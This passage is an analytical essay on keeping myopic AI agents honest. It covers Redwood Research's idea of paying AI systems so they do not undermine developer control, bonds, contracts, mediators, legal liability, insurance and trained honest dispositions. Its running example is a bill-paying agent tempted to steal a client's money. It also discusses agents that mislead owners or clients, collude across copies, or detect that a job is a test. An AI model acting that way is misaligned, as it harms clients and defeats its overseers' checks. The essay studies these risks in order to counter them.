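Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some AI systems may well want things that developers can easily provide. Its main example is a system that wants a high reward score and doesn't care whether the resulting update affects the version in use. Developers could compute that update on a copy and never deploy the copy. They would give the system a high score at the end of each task unless they caught it undermining their control, and might add a small bonus for good work.

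To find the right payment, developers would offer the system a choice on a real task between a certain payment and a gamble. The gamble gives a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing the system wants most, and otherwise a neutral outcome, such as no payment. Developers adjust the payment until the system is roughly indifferent. If they then pay it reliably, and the system has no other unwelcome aims, it should try to undermine them only if it thinks its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that they will pay. A system that is 80% confident of being paid would need to think its chance of success was above about 79%.

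Myopia makes this easier. The method assumes that the system's wants are separate for each task, so developers can repeat the offer and see how the choice changes. They can't do that with a system that wants its weights stored forever, since they will either store them or not. The method also pays the system immediately. Some researchers have proposed deals in which an AI system confesses to sabotage and receives resources many years later, but a myopic agent would place no value on such a promise. A deal with it would have to be completed within the episode, for example by paying it as soon as someone confirms a flaw it pointed out in its own work.

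This wouldn't necessarily save the client's 400. If the agent takes the money because the job's scoring rewards that, a guaranteed high score removes its reason to do so. If it wants the money itself, the owner still has to pay 350.

Redwood Research thinks finding out what a system wants is probably the biggest obstacle. When the writer tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6, offering charity donations and praise, the model generally denied having such preferences, and in one of two trials it wouldn't choose between the options. The system may also not believe the offer, as with honest tests.

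Paying a system can also backfire. Redwood Research imagines one whose motivation is 90% desires that are easy to satisfy and 10% desire for power. Once it was paid, only the desire for power would still motivate it, although it would still lose the payment if caught misbehaving. A paid system might also try less hard, and training it to try harder could make it care less about losing the payment. However, a well-paid agent is harder for an outsider to bribe, which matters for a myopic agent with no long-term loyalties to weigh against a bribe.

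### What bonds cost and what they can't cover

Locking a stake of 350 for a day at 3% a year costs an owner about three cents, which is negligible compared with a fee of 50. But an owner whose agents do a thousand such jobs at once needs 350,000, which small operators may not have. Honest work becomes unprofitable if locking the stake costs more than the fee, which in the running example means more than about 14% of the stake per job.

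Gatta and colleagues suggest paying a return on the stake or accepting assets that have few other uses. They also find that when locking up money is expensive, a larger stake can make a patient agent with a lot of business more tempted to cheat, because it reduces the honest earnings the agent would lose by cheating. The effect depends on future earnings, so it doesn't arise for a fully myopic agent.

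**False accusations.** Suppose evaluators wrongly punish an honest agent with probability e, and it keeps its fee but loses its bond. The condition for honesty becomes

(p − e) × B ≥ G − f.

With a detection probability p of 0.5 and a false accusation rate e of 0.05, the bond has to be about 778 instead of 700, and an honest agent loses 39 of its 50 fee on average. At e = 0.1 the bond is 875 and the average loss is 87.5, so no honest agent would take the job. Honest work is worthwhile only if e is at most one eighth of p, where one eighth is the fee divided by the 400. Bonds therefore need evaluators who rarely accuse honest agents, and doubling the bond to make up for poor detection also doubles the loss from each false accusation.

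Some false accusations will be deliberate. If the client receives the forfeited bond, it has a reason to accuse an honest seller. The system could destroy the bond instead, but then a client who was robbed would get no compensation from it. The ERC-8183 draft also lets a client act as its own evaluator, so the client can reject good work and get its fee back. A myopic buying agent would have no reason not to do this. In the reputation models, where myopia looked harmless in buyers, the buyers only chose what to buy and didn't decide whether sellers got paid.

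**Corrupt evaluators.** An agent caught stealing will pay up to the value of its bond for a favourable verdict, so a bigger bond raises the maximum bribe. A developer in the *ERC-8183* thread proposes that evaluators post stakes and that the system assign them to jobs semi-randomly, so that a client can't choose a friendly one. As the developer says, an evaluator must stand to lose more than it can gain from corruption. If the agent's bond is 700, the evaluator's stake must be above 700 even if corrupt verdicts always come to light. Somebody then has to judge the evaluator, and that judge could be bribed too.

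The chain can end in a check that needs no judgement, such as a receipt from the electricity company or a proof that a program can verify. Crapis and colleagues allow the evaluator to be such a program. Where quality is a matter of opinion, the evaluator has to be someone with a reputation to lose, or at least someone who isn't myopic.

A bond deters an agent if it exceeds what the agent would gain from misbehaving, which may be far less than the client would lose. For example, a small bond is enough to deter an agent from deleting a company's records to save itself a minute's work, provided the agent knows it would be caught. But if the agent deletes the records anyway, perhaps by mistake, the bond pays for almost none of the damage. If an agent could take a company's entire cash balance, the bond would have to be about as large as the balance to deter it. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026)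 proposes extending penalties beyond the agent's stake to its human owner, who may have more to lose.

No bond, however large, deters an agent that expects to put itself beyond anyone's reach, because the agent doesn't expect anyone to collect. Redwood Research similarly says its payments may gain time with systems that people can still catch, but it doesn't expect them to restrain a system far more powerful than its developers.

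## Contracts, mediators and liable owners

A bond ties up money before a job starts, whereas a contract can deter the same theft with an enforceable promise to pay afterwards. If the payment falls due soon enough, even a fully myopic agent has to take it into account.

### A contract that works at δ = 0

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compare several ways of getting AI models to cooperate. Their prisoner's dilemma has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

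| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two fully myopic agents therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2. Now suppose that both first sign a contract under which a player who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2 points. The payoffs become:

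| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point would be enough to make cooperation the better choice. This comparison doesn't depend on the discount factor, so the contract works at δ = 0 as well as at δ = 0.99. No points change hands when both players keep to it.

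A myopic agent will sign a contract if it counts everything up to the end of the interaction, because signing earns it 2 points and not signing earns 1. An agent trained on one step at a time may not sign, because signing earns nothing by itself. Such an agent needs some reward or approval for signing, or an owner who signs for it.

The contract takes effect only if both players accept it. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie's proof that unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

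A contract in the bill-paying example might oblige the agent to pay the client T if it keeps the 400. Honest dealing is then at least as profitable as keeping the money when p × T ≥ 350, the same condition as for a bond, with T in place of B. Unlike a bond, a contract doesn't require anyone to lock up money beforehand, but somebody has to collect the payment afterwards. An agent with an empty account can promise any sum without being able to pay it, so the contract is usually useful only if the agent's owner signs it.

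A contract also needs terms that an outsider can check. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) argues for agreements that only move rewards between players, because agreements that prescribe actions are harder to enforce and must specify in advance what everyone should do in every situation. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) study contracts that move rewards. They prove that if agents can choose from a rich enough range of these contracts and everyone can see the full state of the game, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (the usual kind for forward-looking agents) gives the best total outcome.

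Real agreements are often vaguer. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language models write their own agreements. Two players cross a small board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each square, and each starts with chips for only some of the colours. In one version, a player can promise to pay for its partner's later moves and then break the promise. If a player reaches the goal, each chip it has left is worth 5 points, so a player that considered only the present move would always break the promise.

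Wyse and colleagues try several remedies. One turns the agreement into a short piece of structured data. The game then transfers the promised chips automatically, and a player who can't supply them scores zero. Another keeps the negotiation as plain conversation, and a separate model rereads it on every turn to decide whether the promise covers the move. They report that contracts the models negotiated themselves can produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. One reason they give for preferring contracts to reputation here is that anyone can start and stop an AI agent at will, so it may never have a stable reputation to protect.

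### Handing the decision to a mediator

A *mediator* is a third party that plays the game for any player who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule can be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone.

If the other player has delegated, a player earns 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting directly, because the mediator would then defect on the other player's behalf. If the other player hasn't delegated, both choices have the same result. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better, and this again doesn't depend on future payoffs.

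A mediator's advantage over a contract is that nobody has to collect a fine. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated market with both devices. A trader who breaks a contract in this market pays the victim 6 units, twice the value of one traded unit. Mediation has no fee, and a trader who delegates gives up only the option to cheat.

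However, the mediator must be able to act for the players, so it must control whatever they could misuse. For a bill-paying agent, such a mediator is much the same as an escrow program that pays the billers directly.

### What CoopEval found

Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points. For contracts and mediators, each player proposed a design, the players voted, and the winning design took effect if the players accepted it.

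The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which better-scoring models gradually displaced worse-scoring ones.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners also on record | 23% | not computed |
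| Reputation, with only the partner's own record | 32% | not computed |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected nearly all the time, and selection then removed the remaining cooperation. With contracts, mediators or repetition, selection favoured cooperation, which is much more encouraging for a marketplace that keeps whichever agents earn the most.

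A theorem in the paper gives a reason why one might have expected the mechanisms to do equally well. If a game has a stable outcome and another outcome that is better for every player, contracts and mediators can each make the better outcome an equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller kind of reputation can do so too, but only if the chance of another round is high enough. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who expects permanent retaliation has reason to cooperate only if that chance is at least one half. Contracts and mediators work without this condition, which is the formal reason to prefer them for myopic agents.

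The theorem doesn't promise that the better outcome will happen. Everyone rejecting the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium too.

The experiment used no myopic agents, but its results for contracts and mediators should carry over to them better than its results for reputation. Agents receive all the points in a contract game within a single dealing, so an agent that ignores later dealings faces the same payoffs as one that doesn't. However, the software running the game detected every move and enforced every payment, so in the terms used for bonds, p was 1 and no agent could disappear.

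Contracts also moved points between players, and some models handled this badly. Averaged over the four games, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the full cooperative payoff under contracts, which was possible only at other players' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%, and in the public goods game it averaged less than it would have if everyone had defected, though its results varied very widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues call it overly nice in places. An agent that signs too readily could lose its client money even if both sides keep the contract perfectly. With mediators, GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best move and then randomised anyway to stay unpredictable.

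Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. In theory, a lower chance should make a good record less valuable, but reputation worked better when the chance was lower. With only the partner's own record visible, the average payoff was 1.54 at a 70% chance, 1.41 at 80% and 1.32 at 90%, where 1 means that all defect and 2 that all cooperate. With the fuller record, the payoffs were 1.47, 1.36 and 1.41, a less consistent pattern. Results for repeated play with one partner hardly changed.

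Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times. They say that single combinations may not reach statistical significance, and they rely on totals over more than 50,000 decisions. Some of the odd pattern may therefore be chance, but it fits their finding that, under reputation, the models cooperated *less* with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet. Models that do this are not calculating the value of a good record. In the donation games of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, cooperation fell as the discount factor fell. The two designs differ in too many respects to say which result is typical.

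### A simulated future

It may be possible to run an exact copy of an AI agent before dealing with it, which human traders have never been able to do with each other. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether two agents could use this to get the benefits of repeated play from a single encounter.

Showing both agents one simulation of their encounter isn't enough to make them cooperate. Agents who have watched it know that they are the real ones and that nobody will react to what they do next, so they defect. Because they defect whatever the simulation showed, the simulated agents' conduct doesn't matter either.

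Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and the agents inside that one, and so on. At each level, the machine has a small probability of not simulating further, so the chain eventually ends. An agent asked to act has seen some number of nested simulations below it and can't tell whether it is real or simulated. Only the real agents' moves determine payoffs.

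Suppose the machine simulates with probability s at each level, and both agents follow the rule "cooperate unless a simulation below showed a defection". An agent that has seen only cooperation is the real one with probability 1 − s. If it cooperates, the real players end up with 2 each. If it defects, there are two cases. When it is real, it gets 3. When it is simulated, every level above sees the defection and defects as well, so the real player ends up with 1. Defecting is therefore worth

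3 × (1 − s) + 1 × s = 3 − 2s,

and cooperating is at least as good when s is one half or more. At s = 0.9, defecting is worth 1.2 against 2.

The same rule also needs a discount factor of one half in a game that really repeats. Kovarik and colleagues prove in general that their device is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which the simulation probability takes the place of the discount factor δ. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real encounter to the last. The device involves no real future, which seems to be what a myopic agent needs.

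Whether the claim holds for a myopic agent depends on what the agent disregards. Kovarik and colleagues assume that simulated agents care only about their effect on the real world, not about what happens in their own simulated one. An agent that values only the real outcome of the present dealing satisfies that assumption, so the claim holds for it even if its discount factor between dealings is 0.

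An agent that values only the payoff from its own current action doesn't satisfy it. If the agent cares about the points it sees in front of it, real or simulated, the first table of payoffs applies unchanged, and defecting earns one more point at every level. If only a real move earns it anything, it expects 3 × (1 − s) from defecting and 2 × (1 − s) from cooperating, so it defects for any s. The deterrent in the calculation above came entirely from the case where the agent is simulated and a different copy, acting later, suffers for what it did. That case doesn't deter an agent that gives no weight to later steps or to other copies.

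Training on one step at a time aims to produce this second kind of agent. A developer could reward simulated copies for the real outcome, but that would teach them to act for a payoff that somebody else collects later. Redwood Research's hope that an agent's separate actions won't collude depends on agents not learning to do this. So joint simulation can substitute for a real future only if the agent cares about something beyond its own move.

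For an agent that cares about its own simulated points, the remedy is a penalty inside the simulation, like the one that deters an agent when it suspects that a job is a test. If half of all jobs are tests that the agent can't distinguish from real ones, and theft gains 350 over honest work in a real job but immediately loses 350 in a test, then the agent gains nothing on average by stealing, and this works without any recursion.

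Both versions need simulations that the agent can't recognise. Kovarik and colleagues think this is realistic in a simple case, where two donors each send a program to a trusted third party. The third party runs the simulations and pays out whatever the top-level programs decide. They expect it to become much harder if the agents use their owners' online bank accounts, because the third party would then need a convincing copy of the bank. An agent that pays a client's bills is much closer to the second case. Cooperation also unravels if there is a known limit on the number of simulations. Agents who see the maximum number know that they are real, so the problem is the same as when everyone knows which job is last.

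### A lasting name over short-lived agents

An agent that will never care about its next client may still work for someone who does. The economist David Kreps described how this can work among people in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990). In his example, each seller serves one customer and then retires, so customers have no reason to trust any of them. This changes if each seller buys a firm's name when starting work and sells it when retiring, and customers trust the name only as long as nobody has cheated under it. Nobody will buy the name from a seller who cheated, so sellers deal honestly if the name would sell for more than the gain from cheating once.

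Even with transferable identities, a myopic agent could respond to the resale price of its name only if the money arrived within its own horizon. It is simpler for the owner to keep the name and replace the agents as needed. The owner then bears the full gain or loss from the name's reputation. With a discount factor of 0.99 per job, a client who pays 50 each time is worth 4,950 in later fees to the owner, compared with a one-shot gain of 350.

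An owner has even more to lose if its clients talk to each other. With ten such clients, it could lose 49,500 over one theft. The gain would grow in proportion only if the owner robbed all ten at once, and it would still be just 3,500.

Names can also mislead. Steven Tadelis, in *What's in a Name?* (1999), studied a market of good and bad sellers where firms' names change hands and customers can't see when it happens. He found no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy the good names, so a good name is always somewhat less reassuring than its history suggests. Similarly, when an owner replaces the model behind a service and keeps the reviews, clients may be reading about a system that is no longer running. But the owner stays the same and will suffer if the new model steals, so it has a reason to test the replacement first.

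Developers also have reputations, and their stake is the widest because a theft by one copy of a model is evidence about all the others. But developers see the least of what happens on any particular job, and clients may blame whoever they dealt with and never learn which model was involved.

These arrangements work only if clients can identify the owner, because an owner who can change names as easily as its agents can is no more accountable than they are. Gatta and colleagues call this requirement economic identity.

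### Passing the owner's loss to the agent

The owner cares about the 4,950, but the agent is holding the 400. The approval term in MONA, the one-step training method from Google DeepMind, offers a way to connect them. When the overseer scores an action, she can subtract the reputational loss she expects it to cause. The agent then doesn't have to consider next month's clients, because today's score already accounts for them.

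Suppose she believes that a client would notice a theft half the time and then leave for good. The expected loss is 0.5 × 4,950 = 2,475. If the agent's takings and her approval count in the same units, stealing is worth 400 − 2,475 = −2,075 to the agent and honest work is worth 50, so the agent pays the bills even at δ = 0.

Farquhar and colleagues did not propose approval for this purpose, but a client's trust is one of the long-term consequences an overseer can foresee.

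However, approval can reflect only what the overseer sees. If she checks one job in ten, the agent expects a tenth of the disapproval, or about 248, which is less than the 350 it would gain from theft. Unlike someone who relies on bonds, she can increase the penalty at no cost. A score of −3,500 for a theft, seen one time in ten, is enough to offset the gain. But if she also mistakes honest work for theft even 2% of the time, an honest agent expects to lose 70 on a job that pays 50, and it will learn to avoid the work. And no score, however low, deters a kind of theft that she never sees.

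She also has to foresee the consequences of the agent's actions. Most people can predict that a robbed client will leave, but it is harder to predict that clients will drift away from an agent that tells them a payment "has gone out" when it is still in a queue. An agent trained on her approval will have no reason to avoid that phrase until she learns that it drives clients away. She can learn this from earlier complaints and judge later jobs more strictly, though under MONA's rule she can't score an action by the complaints it produced.

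An agent with a reputation to protect has a reason to play down a late payment to its clients. If it acts for its owner's approval instead, it has a reason to mislead the owner.

The owner may also have a motive to approve of theft. If the owner keeps the money an agent takes, and clients would notice only one theft in twenty, the owner gains 350 and expects to lose about 248 in reputation. An owner restrained only by reputation would then have no reason to disapprove of the theft. Approval passes the owner's incentives on to the agent, and reputation alone gives the owner bad incentives where clients can't see what the agent does.

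### Who pays when an agent does harm

The law can add a loss that doesn't depend on clients leaving, but that loss has to fall on the agent's owner. The agent usually owns nothing, and its myopic objective gives no weight to a court judgment two years from now. For an owner who discounts at 3% a year, a judgment of 400 in two years is equivalent to losing about 377 today, so the delay hardly matters.

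Some legal authorities have refused to let owners avoid liability by blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a refund, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

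Whether the owner or the developer should pay is less settled. The owner decides what the agent can have access to and how closely to watch it, while the developer decides how to train it, including whether to train it to ignore everything after the current job. The owner may have no way of finding out whether it was trained that way. Making only the owner liable would encourage spending limits and supervision but do little to improve training, and making only the developer liable would have the opposite effect. It seems sensible to divide liability according to which of the two could have prevented the harm.

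The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, puts some of the burden on developers. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were not careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a system can become liable as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

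The directive would probably not help the client who lost 400, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death and injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A family could claim against the developer if a defect caused an agent to wipe their photographs, but if the agent kept their bill money, they would have to rely on their contract with the owner or on national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

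Liability has a limit similar to that of bonds. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that someone who can't pay for all the harm they cause ignores the part they can't pay for, and so takes too little care.

Suppose a small firm with assets of 50,000 runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of losing a client 400,000. Supervision would remove the risk for 2,000 a year, which is worthwhile because the expected harm is 4,000 a year. But the firm can lose no more than its 50,000, so its own expected loss is only 500 a year, and it saves money by not supervising the agent. A firm about to close has even less to lose, much like an agent about to retire.

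### Insurance

One answer is to require the firm to buy insurance for the full 400,000. If the insurer can see whether the firm supervises its agent, it charges about 4,000 a year without supervision and almost nothing with it, so the firm pays for supervision to save 2,000. Because the premium is due now, it also influences an owner who is nearly as short-sighted as the agent.

Shavell pointed out that such firms won't usually buy this cover by choice, because they would be paying 4,000 to avoid an expected loss of 500. The law would have to require it. He also showed that insurance can make things worse when insurers can't observe care. The premium is then the same whether or not the firm takes care, and a fully insured firm doesn't even have its 50,000 at stake.

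AI agents are harder to insure in one respect, because thousands of firms may run copies of the same model. A flaw that leads one copy to steal may lead the rest to steal in the same week, and insurers prefer losses that don't happen all at once. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

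An insurer can check whether an agent's account has a payment limit of 100, even though it can't readily tell whether the agent has a horizon of one job or a thousand. If the policy required that limit, the agent could take at most 100 from the client instead of 400, whatever the agent cares about.

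## Trained dispositions to deal honestly

A payment limit protects a client without changing the agent. Developers can also try to train the agent to have a disposition to deal honestly. This disposition can restrain a myopic agent because it need not depend on concern for the future.

A shopkeeper might give correct change to keep her customers, or because she owes it after a sale that has already happened. An agent with δ = 0 lacks the first kind of reason, since it gives no weight to future payoffs such as next week's fees. But it can still act on an agreement it made with a client this morning, as long as it has a record of it.

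Suppose that training gives the bill-paying agent an aversion to breaking agreements, worth h to it at the moment it would break one. Honest dealing then pays when

f + h ≥ G,

so h must be at least 350. The discount factor doesn't appear in this condition, and neither does the detection probability. If clients notice only half of thefts, a bond has to be 700, but an aversion of 350 is enough even if clients never notice anything, because the agent itself knows what it agreed to do.

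A large enough gain, however, outweighs an aversion of fixed size. If the client doubles the job, the one-shot gain rises to 700 and the agent takes the money. An agent that never treats theft as an option would not steal, however large the sum.

*Open Problems with Myopia* allows for both kinds of honest agent, since an agent can pursue any goal myopically, including the goal of not pressing the button. Xu and Hubinger add that any sequence of actions maximises some myopic objective. This is true of a lifetime of honest bookkeeping and of a lifetime of theft. They warn that knowing an agent is myopic therefore does not guarantee that it is safe. The same point means that a developer can in principle combine a short horizon with honest dealing, if training produces the right goal.

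Training a myopic agent to keep its promises is not quite enough, because it may make promises without considering whether it can keep them. For example, it may tell a client that it will pay a bill by Friday because saying so gets it the job now. When Friday comes, it does its best to keep its word, but the payment may still be late. The agent therefore also needs a disposition not to promise what it doesn't expect to deliver. It can have this disposition without caring about the future, because it only has to compare what it says with what it currently believes.

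### Why anyone would choose a conscience

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a purely self-interested person would choose to stop being purely self-interested. He compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever benefits it most in each case, given what it expects others to do. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. A player in a prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting against any particular opponent. But opponents who can tell the two types apart will cooperate only with constrained maximisers, so a straightforward maximiser gets few chances to exploit anyone.

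This argument doesn't depend on reputation. It applies to two people who meet only once, provided each can tell what the other is like.

The economist Robert Frank asked much the same question in the title of a 1987 paper, *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?* Frank thought the answer was yes, if other people could detect the conscience. Someone who feels guilty about cheating, and shows it in ways that are hard to fake, will find partners even for ventures in which cheating could not be caught.

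In both arguments, people choose an honest disposition for the dealings it will bring them, and later have to act on it when cheating would benefit them more. With an AI agent, the developer or owner, who cares about years of fees, can choose the disposition, and the agent can act on it with no regard for the future.

It is less clear what such a disposition consists of. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, finds two accounts of it in Gauthier's book. The disposition could be a fixed mechanism, such as a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes a person cooperate whatever she would prefer at the time. It could also be a change in her preferences, so that she now wants to cooperate with people like herself more than she wants the gain from cheating. MacIntosh argues that cooperation from a mechanism is neither voluntary nor rational, while cooperation from a preference is no longer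 a constraint, because she is doing what she most wants. He thinks the preference account is right.

For a developer, the practical difference between the two dispositions matters more than whether the agent's honesty counts as rational. The aversion worth 350 is a preference, so a large enough sum outweighs it. Never considering theft is closer to a mechanism. It works at any sum, but it may also apply where it shouldn't, for instance when the client changes her mind and tells the agent to keep the remaining money.

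MacIntosh also explains why the disposition has to be permanent. If two people move in turn, the second mover benefits from her disposition only until the first mover has cooperated. After that, she would do best to drop it and defect. If everyone knows she can drop it, the disposition reassures nobody. The bill-paying agent is a second mover, since the client has already handed over the 400 when the agent decides what to do.

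Software has an advantage here because an agent's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) usually stay fixed during a job. But its input changes. One added sentence made Qwen3-8B look further ahead in a repeated game, and a persuasive message or a long chain of the agent's own reasoning might similarly override a disposition that seemed permanent.

### How reliably others must recognise it

A short calculation shows when the disposition benefits the agent that has it. In a prisoner's dilemma, let T be the payoff to a lone defector, R to each of two cooperators, P to each of two defectors, and S to a lone cooperator. Call an agent "disposed" if it cooperates with those it takes to be disposed as well, and let r be the share of disposed agents. Let m be the chance that two disposed agents recognise each other and cooperate, and z the chance that an undisposed agent exploits a disposed one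 by passing as disposed. In all other meetings, both sides defect.

A disposed agent then earns on average

P + r × m × (R−P) − (1−r) × z × (P−S),

and an undisposed agent earns

P + r × z × (T−P).

Comparing the two, the disposition pays when

m/z > (T−P)/(R−P) + (1−r)(P−S)/(r(R−P)).

With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and equal numbers of each type, the right side is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so disposed agents must be more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise each other as to fall for a cheat for the disposition to be an advantage. If they recognise each other 80% of the time (m) and fall for a cheat 20% of the time (z), their average payoff is 1.7, compared with 1.4 for undisposed agents. If z rises to 40%, disposed agents average 1.6 and undisposed agents 1.8.

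Gauthier gives the same condition, with payoffs scaled so that T is 1 and S is 0. In his example R is two-thirds and P is one-third, which raises the required ratio to 3 when the population is evenly split. Disposed people would do better than the rest if they cooperated in two-thirds of their encounters with each other and avoided exploitation in four-fifths of their encounters with others, which would make the ratio about 3.3.

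The condition becomes much harder to meet when disposed agents are rare. The table uses the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Share of disposed agents | Recognition must exceed deception by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 51.5 |

If nobody can tell the types apart, m equals z and the ratio is 1. The right side is always greater than 1 because T is greater than R, so an unrecognisable disposition is never advantageous, however common it is. A marketplace that keeps its highest earners would then eliminate it, much as the tournament with the shortest matches eliminated GPT-4o mini. A marketplace that admitted only agents with a verified disposition would raise r among its members and make the condition easier to meet.

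Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* adds accidental exploitation to Gauthier's model, which could happen if only one of two agents disposed to cooperate recognises the other. Franssen also objects that Gauthier's argument works for a single actor who enters a population of people who simply follow rules, but not in general for two rational actors who confront each other. This objection seems less damaging for AI agents than for people, because a developer deciding how to train one new agent for a market of already trained agents is close to the case Franssen allows. The objection applies in full if all developers are choosing at once and each waits to see what the others do.

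The client who hires a bill-paying agent can use a simpler version. The agent moves second, so nobody can exploit it and the last term drops out. Stealing brings the agent 400, honest work brings 50, and not getting the job brings nothing, so the ratio is 400/50 = 8. Without a reputation or any legal liability, an honest agent does better than a dishonest one only if clients are more than eight times as likely to hire it. A client who hired 80% of honest applicants would have to turn away more than 90% of dishonest ones.

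Some writers doubt that people can ever verify such a disposition. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence. The essay considers a bargain in which people let a young AI system grow far more powerful in exchange for a share of its gains. It argues that even if the system could bind itself, people couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. It compares such a system to a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics but cheats everyone who looks gullible.

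Programs that can read each other may do better. The essay describes work from 2014 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on FairBot, a program that cooperates in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is entirely different. FairBot is in effect a constrained maximiser with perfect recognition, and its cooperation does not depend on future interactions. But it must prove what the other program will do before cooperating, and nobody knows how to prove such things about a large language model.

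### Teaching a model to be selfish or Kantian

People may have a sense of honour because a good reputation was useful to our ancestors. On the standard account, which *If Anyone Builds It* endorses, the benefits of a good reputation came too late for evolution to make people honest only when honesty helped them. A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to produce. *If Anyone Builds It* expresses doubt that AI training will produce honesty in the same way. This seems even less likely for a myopically trained agent, since its training never rewards it for having a good reputation. A developer who wants an agent with this disposition has to train for it directly.

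According to the essay, weaker AI systems may keep their deals if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people, but this will probably stop working in a superintelligence. An AI system doesn't need to be superintelligent to pay bills, so the more hopeful case mostly applies to the client.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to maximise its own expected payoff. They trained another, of a type economists call *homo moralis*, to give equal weight to its own expected payoff and to what it would get if the other player followed the same strategy. The second objective is a formal version of Kant's idea that people should act on rules they could want everybody to follow.

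Each version learned from just 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. Lu and colleagues drew the payoffs at random, calculated the best strategy under the chosen objective, and wrote out the reasoning step by step. They mostly kept examples in which other motives, such as altruism or a dislike of inequality, would have led to a different answer.

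They then tested the models in 50 sessions, running each game in a separate conversation so that no reputation could form. The table shows how often each cooperated, as a percentage. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with 112 participants.

| | Moving first | Moving second, after cooperation | Moving second, after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 31 | 6 |
| GPT-4o before training | 97 | 98 | 2 |
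| Selfish version | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Kantian version | 98 | 89 | 6 |

The middle column matters most to the client because it covers the case where she has cooperated and the agent, already holding her 400, moves second. Training on the selfish objective cut cooperation in that column from 98% to zero, while training on the Kantian objective mostly preserved it.

Instructing GPT-4o to be selfish, or to balance self-interest with morality, did not reliably produce either behaviour. Fine-tuning worked better, but the version trained to be selfish always cooperated when moving first, even though defecting was the better choice given its stated beliefs about the other player. Lu and colleagues suspect that it learned this habit from its training examples, in many of which cooperating first was the best move.

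The training also carried over only partly to other games. In a trust game, one player can hand money to another, who then returns some of it or keeps it all. A purely selfish player would never return anything, but the selfish version returned money 55% of the time, compared with 88% for the Kantian version and 95% for GPT-4o before training. In a simulated market with two sellers, the Kantian version set the lowest prices of the three models, whether the instructions hinted at collusion or stressed competition.

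The Kantian objective does not always favour keeping one's word. In the one variant where the Kantian version usually betrayed a cooperative partner, the two players earned 100 points in total when one betrayed the other, compared with 90 when both cooperated. People who are equally likely to play either role therefore earn more on average if they all betray whoever moves first than if they all cooperate, so the objective can favour betrayal.

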